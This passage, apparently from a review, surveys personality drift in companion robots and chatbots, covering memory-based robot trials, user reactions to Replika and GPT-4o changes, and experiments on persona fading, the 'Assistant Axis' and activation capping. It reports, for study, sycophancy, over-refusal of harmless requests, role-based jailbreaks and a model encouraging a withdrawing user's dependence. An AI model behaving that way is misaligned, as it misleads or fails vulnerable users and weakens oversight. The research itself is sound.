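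When a robot adapts, a user's fading interest can also cause drift. The woman in the household example may have given long answers in the first weeks and short ones by the spring. If the robot records that she prefers brief exchanges, it will start fewer conversations and she will have less to answer. Her behavior changed first, but by the ninth month the robot also talks less because of what it has stored in memory. None of the fixed robots could have shown this loop.

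### Trials of robots with a memory

Robots that remember their users offer a closer comparison. For *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (2022), Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks recruited 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged eight to ten, to have five conversations of about 15 minutes each with a robot called Hero over two months. Hero told every child a continuing story about its part in a Robot Olympics. From the second session on, it also used a memory with 24 of the children, but not with the other 22.

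The memory version used the child's name, referred back to favourite animals or foods, picked topics to match the child's interests and greeted the child with a secret handshake they had made up together. The child's choices in the story carried over to later sessions. The comparison version made general remarks of the same length, waved instead of doing the handshake, and chose topics at random. The two versions differed about once a minute.

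Children who met the remembering robot stayed very willing to continue throughout. After the last session, their median rating was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the other group's had fallen from 4.6 to 4.3. The difference in that session was statistically significant. But the overall test of whether the two groups changed differently over time narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and the researchers compared the groups session by session to explore a trend they had already noticed. The benefit is likely, but it would be good to see it replicated in a longer trial.

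The result for closeness is firmer. Children's ratings of how close they felt to the robot fell by more than half a point in both groups, but they fell less when the robot had memory. The final averages were 3.95 with memory and 3.41 without. The researchers suggest that children may have first rated the friendship they imagined and later the one they had. If so, the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the relationship got worse.

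In video recordings, which did not depend on the children's own ratings, 44% of children smiled when the robot did the handshake, compared with 14% of those who got a wave. When the robot referred to something personal, 36% smiled, compared with 6% for the general version. But the children did not tell the remembering robot any more about themselves or rate it as significantly more similar to them.

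So memory changed how children responded but barely changed the robot's dispositions, because professional writers had composed the dialogue in advance, with gaps for stored answers. A child who liked sheep heard about sheep, but the same rule produced the remark in the second session and the fifth. A program could fill such gaps for years without changing character. As a robot stores more facts about its owner, a tester should expect it to say different things and should not count those differences as drift.

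Language models remove that limit because they can generalise from what they retrieve. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) built a memory of this kind for Kim, a humanoid robot head with 14 air-driven actuators for its expressions and movements. They asked participants for six details, such as their name, a favourite comfort food and a dream destination, and entered the answers into Kim's memory by hand. A week later, 43 participants watched two edited videos of Kim answering the same six prompts. In one, Kim suggested a general option such as pizza. The other was made individually for each participant, so Kim might suggest ramen and mention that it was their favourite.

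People rated the robot's sociability at 4.40 with memory and 3.77 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The largest gains were for trustworthiness and warmth. People did not find the robot with memory more disturbing (the averages were 4.22 and 4.23), and they did not rate it significantly more lifelike or more capable of acting on its own. When they had to choose, 27 preferred the version with memory and 16 preferred the one without, a difference that could be due to chance.

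Most participants were students watching at a computer, and each saw a robot recall mild, favourable facts in a single sitting. The experiment shows that remembering a preference makes a good impression. People may react very differently to a robot that mentions an old quarrel in the seventh month.

Kim's rule for choosing memories is worth following through, because it would behave differently after months than it did in the videos. The system first finds memories that resemble the current situation and then ranks them by

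R = 50 · sim + S

S = [3 · max(0, 1 − 0.1d) + 2 · ln(1 + n) + 1.5 · max(0, 1 − 0.05u)] · (1 + 0.5 · √(v² + a²))

Here sim is the similarity between the memory and the situation, from 0 to 1. The variable d is the number of days since the robot saved the memory, n is the number of times the robot has retrieved it, and u is the number of days since the last retrieval. The scores v and a describe how pleasant and how agitated the user's emotion was.

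The age term reaches zero after 10 days and the recent-use term after 20, but the retrieval count never decays. Each retrieval therefore makes the next one more likely, and after a few months the count accounts for most of S.

Suppose the household robot used the same rule. It has retrieved its note about not asking before orders 30 times, most recently today, and the note has no emotional charge. The note's S is 2 · ln 31 + 1.5, or about 8.4. The woman's one refusal is two months old, and the robot has never retrieved it. Its S is zero however upset she was, because the emotion score only multiplies the rest. To rank above the note, the refusal would have to be more similar to the present situation by 0.17, which is a large gap when both concern the same pill box. The robot passes several memories to the model, so the refusal may still be among them, but this becomes less likely with every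 order.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues designed the strength score to settle close cases and prevent irrelevant recall. Their videos could not have shown this effect because the team had filled the memory in advance. They call for a study over several weeks in which memories build up naturally.

In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two small NAO humanoid robots separate personalities and separate memories. Each personality is five numbers from 1 to 5, one for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Software turns the numbers into phrases such as "extremely outgoing" in the instructions to a language model. The researchers recorded pairs of robots that differed on one trait and showed the videos to 75 people, 15 for each trait.

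Viewers picked out the robot with more openness or extraversion 93.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and the more conscientious one 66.7% of the time. They also rated each personality as consistent, but only from a short recording. For conscientiousness, their ratings of how clearly the two robots differed were not reliably above the neutral midpoint.

This weak result matters for a household robot. Hasan and colleagues explain that conscientiousness usually shows more in goal-directed conduct over a long time than in conversational style. Such conduct includes asking before placing an order, remembering a changed dose and finishing a task. From a first impression, an owner will probably notice that a robot has become more or less chatty more easily than that it has become more or less careful.

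Another 15 people watched the robots with and without long-term memory. They rated the robots with memory about two and a half points higher on the five-point scale for recall and awareness of preferences, and about one point higher for naturalness. Viewers noticed memory, but the comparison doesn't show that it altered the robots' personalities, which stayed fixed in the instructions.

Even with fixed numbers, behaviour could still change over a longer period, because the language model also plans from a growing memory. Hasan and colleagues leave long deployments and adaptive personalities to future work.

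### Robots sold as developing a character

Sony sells its robot dog aibo, and Casio its small furry robot Moflin, as companions whose character develops as they live with an owner. That description could be true of several very different designs.

| What may lie behind the promise | What changes | How a tester could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that unlock on a schedule | A calendar or a counter of use | Robots in different homes change in the same order |
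| Settings and programs that the owner picks | The owner's choices | Restoring the settings restores the behaviour |
| Stored facts in prewritten remarks | The facts | Exchanging two robots' records exchanges the facts and little else |
| Stored experiences that a model reads before acting | The memory, and perhaps the dispositions | An early copy of the memory brings back early conduct, even in new situations |
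| Trait scores or weights that the robot updates | The scores or weights | The change remains after the tester clears the memory |

Karotz owners chose settings, and Hero used stored facts. The two NAO robots had the fourth design, but nobody ran them long enough to see what it would do. Lan's simulated agents, whose trait scores changed with events, had the fifth, but they had no bodies or human owners. Real products may combine several designs, and an update from the maker can replace one with another.

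Only the last two let a robot's experience change how it behaves in situations it has not met before. But if a robot pet begins with clumsy movements and gains new ones on a schedule over several weeks, its owner will see a creature growing up, and will probably believe that her kindness contributed. A maker could test that belief by giving identical robots to gentle and rough owners. If the robots end up the same, the treatment made no difference.

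Owners' devotion to a robot doesn't show whether its personality has changed. Zhao and McEwen recall that some owners of Sony's earlier AIBO became so attached that they held funerals for it when the company ended support. Their grief was real, but people have also grown fond of Roombas that could not learn the layout of a home.

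## What users reported when companion chatbots were changed

Companies have twice changed a popular chatbot so abruptly that researchers could compare what users wrote before and after. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role play from the app. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year, with GPT-5. Neither product has a body, and most of the evidence is about their users. But unlike Roomba owners, whose machines stayed the same, these users were reacting to software that had changed.

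### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". Only subscribers had been able to use the feature, but users without a subscription apparently noticed a personality change too. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

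In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts made to Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day afterwards, and from roughly 25% to 38% of all posts. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, because the forums had become four times as busy.

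The mood of a forum can also change with the season, so the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. Averaged by day, the negative share fell by one percentage point that year and rose by 11 in 2023. The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two changes:

(after₂₀₂₃ − before₂₀₂₃) − (after₂₀₂₂ − before₂₀₂₂) = 0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

A tester would make the same subtraction with a frozen copy of a robot's memory. No such rise followed another Replika update in June 2023, so users weren't simply objecting to any update.

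Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 clearly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. Joyful posts seemed to increase as well, but many of them were jokes, sarcasm or tips for getting round the new filter. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Posts mentioning refunds rose further, from 3 to 321, though people may be more willing to ask for a refund in public than to describe a breakdown.

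### Mourning, and the offer of the old version

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. The users' expected mourning was 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they did not expect to be significantly more or less disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app, car or game character. The researchers recruited these users through Replika's official channels, with help from its chief executive, so the figures describe what devoted users expect to feel.

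In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that the company had updated the app that day. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had turned cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of the people in each group also read that they could return to the original version. Their average ratings for mourning were as follows:

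| | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to restore the earlier version lowered mourning scores by about 12 points, but they stayed far above the scores for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the same option nearly doubled the mourning score, which had been low. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A robot maker that offers to undo every harmless update might therefore worry its customers needlessly.

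Improvements can also make a companion seem like someone else. In another imagined update, one group of users read that their companion understood language better. A second group read that it could now talk with thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Users answered questions about whether it was still the same companion, with higher scores meaning a greater break. The averages were 18 for no change, 46 for better language and 57 for the many love affairs. Mourning scores averaged 14, 21 and 40, in the same order. So people may see an improved agent as a different one without grieving much for the old one. The daughter might react the same way to a household robot that had become better at its work.

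### GPT-4o and GPT-5

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

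GPT-4o's character had changed during that time as OpenAI updated the model while people were using it. The sycophantic version that the company withdrew in April 2025 was also called GPT-4o.

De Freitas and another group of colleagues compared this episode with the Replika one in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The smaller rise for ChatGPT makes sense, since many people use it only as a tool.

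Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These percentages are much higher than the 0.65% of posts in the earlier Replika study because they exclude posts on other topics.

The two papers agree on the share of negative posts after the Replika update, but for the period before it, one reports 13% and the other about 25%, most likely because they labelled posts differently. Both report a clear rise, which could be anywhere from 13 to 25 percentage points.

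### What Reddit posts cannot show

The 12,793 posts in the first Replika study came from 3,784 people, or about one in 660 of the app's roughly 2.5 million active users at the time. De Freitas told Boles that he expected people who post to react more strongly than the average user. He also could not say how much of the reaction came from the users' own circumstances, such as having few friends offline, and how much from the design of the apps.

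The share of negative posts can also differ from the share of unhappy users. Suppose 100 users each post once a week, and 13 of them are unhappy. If the unhappy users start posting four times a week and the others still post once, the negative share of posts rises from 13% to 37%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The hand-checked posts show that more than this happened to Replika's users, but we can't tell from the percentages how many people were upset, or for how long.

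Posters also read one another's posts, so someone who had noticed no change may find the chatbot colder after seeing many complaints. The researchers counted words, so a post containing "depressed" does not establish that its writer was ill. The posts show that people felt a change, but they don't come with complete records of the conversations, which a tester would need to find out what had changed.

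### Character, choice and lost work

The protests over GPT-4o combined several complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. Over half fitted none of the study's categories.

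Some of these users described losing a character. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", meaning that a different model on the same account was not the same companion. A user with a creative business had lost a working partner without notice. Others objected to OpenAI making the choice for them, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

Lai used word lists to check which complaints occurred together. Of the posts that explicitly complained of losing a choice, 30.6% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The language of friendship and grief appeared in 15.3% of the posts that complained of losing a choice and 13.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", used the language of rights. Word lists miss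 a lot, and 31 posts is a very small sample. Still, people who were angry at being overruled seem not to have been especially likely to be grieving.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Would it apply to a robot that drifted? |
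|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Yes, if the owner noticed the change |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% | Yes |
| Users' rights | 29% | Only partly, since nobody decided on the change |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Only if the owner had to replace the robot |
| Public value and ethics | 25% | Rarely |
| Personal support and shared work | 11% | Yes, if the change upset a routine |

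Complaints about work and about relationships were hard to separate. Of the posts that mentioned personal support or shared work, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. Complaints about rights were the most likely to appear alone. These categories are rough. In a check on 200 posts, agreement between a human reader and a majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 6,270 accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a determined minority could have a large effect on the totals.

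Only some of these posts are evidence about personality. A user can object to a forced switch even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Someone's carefully tuned instructions for writing advertisements can also stop working with a new model that is just as kind. The size of the protest is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's character changed.

### Had the model lost its empathy?

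In early 2026 many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. The user's ten messages were the same for every model. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, with o4-mini, and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales, three of which matter most here:

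| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance. Given how much the scores varied, GPT-5-mini's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 points below GPT-4o's to 0.3 above it, so a large fall on this scale is unlikely. The changes on the other two scales were statistically significant.

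These changes were much larger at certain moments. In one conversation with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. The newer model recognised danger more quickly but was more likely to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional.

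Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable replies included a few moments of unusual understanding, which people remembered. This may be part of the explanation, but they did not ask any users. Empathy scores varied only slightly more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini, and they varied most for o4-mini, which inspired no comparable movement. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

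There are also good reasons to doubt that the test measured what users missed. It used the smallest fifth-generation model through the developer interface, so it left out ChatGPT's instructions and its memories of users. Every model was instructed to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, and nobody compared its scores with human experts' judgements. The typical empathy score was 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from a better one.

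The empathy scale covered recognising and validating what someone feels, but did not separately measure humour, playfulness or reply length. Boles describes GPT-5 as reportedly colder and less sycophantic, and Wu notes that OpenAI acknowledged some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The model's manner therefore probably did change, and people who reported a loss of empathy may have been mislabelling that change.

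Some users may also have blamed the wrong model. After ChatGPT began switching models during emotional conversations, a person who had selected GPT-4o could receive a colder reply from another model and reasonably conclude that GPT-4o had changed. A tester of a home robot that uses several models would need a log of which model produced each answer.

### Ratings that changed without an update

Users' opinions can also change when no company has altered the chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two randomised trials with 3,532 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the main trial, 2,026 people talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

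The researchers made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this by altering the model's internal activity while it was producing an answer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activity at some point in the model, v is the direction in that activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, and λ sets the strength, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. Each participant's λ stayed the same for the whole month, and so did the model's intended warmth.

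On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. About half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions.

The fall resembles the novelty effect in the robot studies, but people's attachment did not fade. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness increased in all groups, and faster with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month they felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

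At the end, 44% of the people in the month-long trial chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to the AI once. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging people found it.

These results suggest that someone who had used a warm model for a year might have found it less engaging by the end and still felt distressed to lose it, so the strong protest over GPT-4o doesn't prove that people were enjoying each conversation more than ever. Ratings of cold models rose with use, so some of the hostility to GPT-5 may have faded after the 30 days the Reddit comparison covered. We can't be sure of that, because nobody in the trial had a warm model replaced by a cold one.

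### When a changed agent seems to be someone else

A friend can change a great deal and still seem like the same person. Strohminger and Nichols studied the limits of this in five experiments on how people judge personal identity (*The Essential Moral Self*, 2014). De Freitas and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people see a change in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive to identity than a change in memories or desires. Later work found a similar pattern in how people see relatives with neurodegenerative diseases.

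If this carried over to the household robot, the daughter should be more bothered that it has stopped correcting her mother about her medicine than that it has forgotten a recipe. Ru, however, warns against assuming that the order of importance is the same for AI as for people.

The companion-app experiments give the idea some support. People who imagined a cold companion mourned more, and their judgement that it was no longer the same companion statistically accounted for much of this link. But participants answered the questions about mourning and identity on the same page, so the analysis can't show which came first. In a further experiment, users saw coldness or the removal of erotic role play as more disruptive to the companion's identity than the removal of facial expressions. A companion's face on a screen may matter less than a robot's physical body.

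Ru applies the idea to embodied agents in a theory of identity discontinuity, which is still untested. Ru proposes that an owner gradually forms a picture of one particular robot, including its familiar voice and movements, its usual habits, goals and values, and the relationship she has built with it through shared events and routines. On the first day the voice is just a product feature, but after months of conversation it may have become a strong sign that this is her robot.

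When the robot changes, Ru suggests, the owner weighs what has stayed the same instead of counting it. Ru gives no formula, but a simple version would be

C = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where m is how well a feature still matches the owner's picture, from 0 to 1, and w is how much that feature matters to her. Suppose the robot's voice is unchanged (m = 1), it talks half as much as before (0.5), and it rarely corrects mistakes (0.2). If the daughter gives these features weights of 2, 3 and 5, C is 0.45. If her mother gives them weights of 5, 4 and 1, C is 0.72. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could watch the same robot change and disagree about whether it is still the same one.

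An owner's beliefs about the cause of a change may matter too. Ru expects people to judge a repaired original differently from a new copy, even if the two behave identically, and to accept a change more easily if they had a say in it. A forum post, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, summarises an MIT Media Lab paper on five online communities, which found that users' distress depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it. Many saw the companion as separate from the company, so they could believe that it still existed but that the platform had trapped or censored it.

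The most important part of Ru's theory for drift is its account of small changes. An owner might adjust her picture of the robot after each one and never notice how much it has changed overall. Or changes that each seemed acceptable might add up until she no longer recognises it. Ru allows for both outcomes but does not say when to expect each. The daughter may be better placed to notice than her mother, since she sees a month's worth of change at each visit.

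### From sudden updates to slow drift

Replika and ChatGPT each changed within days because a company had decided to change it. These cases show what users notice and mind, but not how an agent changes by itself. Users of both products could also compare experiences with thousands of others who saw the same change that week. If a robot drifts in one home, its owner cannot trace the change to a release date, and no other owner will have quite the same complaint.

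Restoring an old version may also be a poor remedy for drift. Returning a robot to its first-day memory would remove the mistaken note about ordering without asking, but also the record of the new dose the doctor prescribed in the sixth month. To fix the mistake without losing the dose, the owner would need someone to find and correct the note.

Complaints are also an unreliable warning. Many users protested when a chatbot became colder, but a robot that slowly becomes more agreeable may please its owner for months. The change in how well OpenAI's models recognised a crisis could matter far more to a vulnerable person than a change of tone, yet it is not among the main reasons Wu found for keeping GPT-4o. A maker who relied on complaints would probably learn that a robot had become less warm long before learning that it had stopped asking for consent.

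## Experiments on drift within one long session

An agent's manner can change during a single conversation, without any update from its maker. Researchers can study this directly because they can hold the weights fixed, control every message and repeat the conversation many times. The experiments below tested language models in text rather than in robots, often with other models playing the users.

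### Why a fixed model changes as its context fills

When the household robot starts its day, its context holds little besides the identity file, which might tell it to ask before ordering. By evening the context also holds hours of conversation with the woman. The instruction is still there, word for word, but it now competes with that conversation. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, so the earlier exchanges also act as examples. If the robot has agreed with her forty times since breakfast, it is more likely to agree again.

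Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how quickly a chatbot stops following its starting instruction. They gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions, such as to always reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations with a Llama 2 model, compliance fell steadily. The model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's replies.

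The researchers looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism that weights earlier words when a model produces the next one. The share of attention that goes to the starting instruction is

π(t) = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ

where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on word i when the model produces word t, and the sum covers the words of the instruction. If attention were spread evenly, a 500-word identity file would get 25% of it in a context of 2,000 words and 1% in a context of 50,000. In the part of the model that the researchers plotted, the share instead stayed almost level while the model was replying and dropped sharply between turns. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. Li and colleagues showed only that falling attention and falling compliance occur together, and their models are now old, but the same kind of fading appears in much newer ones.

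### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, to seven models and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

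The models stayed in character less and less, and the decline was steeper when the user wanted practical help. Their Big Five scores moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model with no character. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model in character from the model without one had fallen by 41%. So the models were returning to their default behaviour, not becoming erratic. They had not run out of context either, since even the longest conversations filled less than three-quarters of it.

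The models were initially worse at following general instructions when they played a character, but in the interviews this gap narrowed as the character faded. On a stricter test, with demands such as using four different conjunctions, accuracy fell steadily over the practical conversations.

The results for safety were mixed. At first, models playing a character were more likely than models without one to answer dangerous requests, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Over time they refused more of the dangerous requests, approaching the rate of the models without a character. But after long interviews they refused more harmless requests too. For example, after 102 rounds, a model playing the film character Juno MacGuff declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address.

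Larger models held their characters better, though even the largest lost some fidelity. Characters faded faster during practical tasks, which make up most of a household robot's work. This fading can be harmful or helpful, depending on how the model behaves by default. A robot that asks before ordering only because its identity file says so loses that protection as its character fades, while a robot whose owner gave it a reckless character becomes safer.

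### Whether the fading stops

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation settles at a limited level. At each turn they measured the distance D between a model's probabilities for its next words and those of a reference model that kept to the user's goal. They then fitted

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the drift should settle around D* = −a/b. For a small Llama model, D* was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal twice along the way.

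However, the conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks. A negative b is weak evidence over so few turns, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even when the underlying drift is still rising.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found no levelling off in 28 turns. The team ran 1,200 conversations in which four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD. After every four turns, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. Leins and colleagues note that the two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. Also, if a character fades towards a default, the decline must stop once it reaches that default.

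Repeating the full description of the character slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Tailored corrections worked best by far, slowing it by 87%. A separate model compared the latest rating of each symptom with the first, then wrote a correction listing what the student model should show more or less of. Using the ratings only to decide when to give a standard reminder worked no better overall than giving it on a fixed schedule.

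The 87% is probably inflated, because the corrections drew on the same 18 symptoms that the panel scored. But the method suggests that telling the robot it has stopped asking about orders would work better than reading it the whole identity file again.

### The Assistant Axis

A model with no assigned character can also drift, because the helpful assistant that users normally meet is itself a character produced by training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far a model is from this default character. Kirk and colleagues used the same kind of direction to make a chatbot warmer or colder.

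The researchers instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They put the same 240 questions to each role under five versions of its instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and discarded answers that did not play the part. For each role they averaged the activity in a middle layer of the model during the remaining answers. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

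v = h̄(assistant) − mean of h̄(role) over all roles

where h̄ is the average activity, a long list of numbers. Projecting the activity during any later reply onto v gives a single score, which is high when the model is close to its default and low when it is closer to some other character.

The researchers altered the models' activity along the direction to test whether it affects behaviour. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. One model, in the role of an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a villainous role.

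The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding kept the models near the assistant end, and writing mostly did too. Conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI moved them away. The researchers also grouped the user messages by content and found which kinds came before high and low scores.

| Messages that moved the model away | Messages that held it in place |
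|---|---|
| Demands that it reflect on how it works | Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist |
| Demands to describe what it experiences | Technical questions |
| Requests to write in a particular voice | Editing |
| Emotional disclosure | Practical how-to questions |

The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. So the model's position depended more on what the user had just said than on its previous position. In the household example, an evening conversation about loneliness could move the robot away from its default, and a request for a shopping list could bring it back.

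Distance from the default makes harmful answers more likely. Across thousands of role prompts, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more dangerous. A tester can therefore use the axis to detect that a model has left its usual character, but not to tell whether the new one is worse.

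### Capping the activity, and what it costs

Lu and colleagues' stabilising method, activation capping, keeps the score from falling below a threshold τ. While the model produces an answer, it replaces the activity h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the score and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the score is 3, the rule adds 2v and brings the score up to 5. If the score is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of the 64 layers in one model and 16 of the 80 in another.

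Capping cut harmful responses to 1,100 role-based attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in longer conversations. In one, as a simulated user withdrew from other people, the uncapped model responded, "I will be with you forever". Given the same user messages, the capped model responded by gently suggesting contact with others.

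The researchers chose the layers and the threshold partly by their results on these same tests, so the method may perform somewhat worse on new ones. Without intervention, the attacks succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, so many would still succeed after a 60% cut. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a robot maker using a hosted model would not have. The researchers did not test whether a capped model can keep up a character its owner wants.

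### Long coding sessions

The conversations in Lu and colleagues' experiments were short and simulated. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions that people had donated from their work with coding agents. Its main comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers copied the context at 12 points in the session and put unrelated questions to the copies.

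Each model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judging model scored every answer from 0, for one that had lost the usual assistant manner, to 3, for one that had kept it fully. The drift gap for model M at point t is

Δ(t, M) = (1/|P|) Σₚ [J̄(filler) − J̄(real session)]

where P is the set of questions and J̄ is the average score for question p. A positive gap means that the real session moved the model further from its usual manner than the filler did. Asked for its favourite programming language after filler, one model explained that it had no personal preferences. After the real session it simply chose Python.

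The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 in the 22 models that Ding and colleagues tested at all 12 points, and was 1.00 in the one tested at a single point. There was almost no gap on plain factual questions. However, all the models read a session that a Claude model had produced, so for most of them the result shows the effect of reading another agent's work rather than doing their own.

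A closer look at four Anthropic models found very different starting points:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.4 either way, but a gap of 0.68 at the first step can't result from slow accumulation. The drift gap alone would not have revealed a change in Opus 4.1, which appears not to have drifted at all by that measure. When asked for a single command with no introduction, it typically gave answers seven to ten times as long after a real session as after filler.

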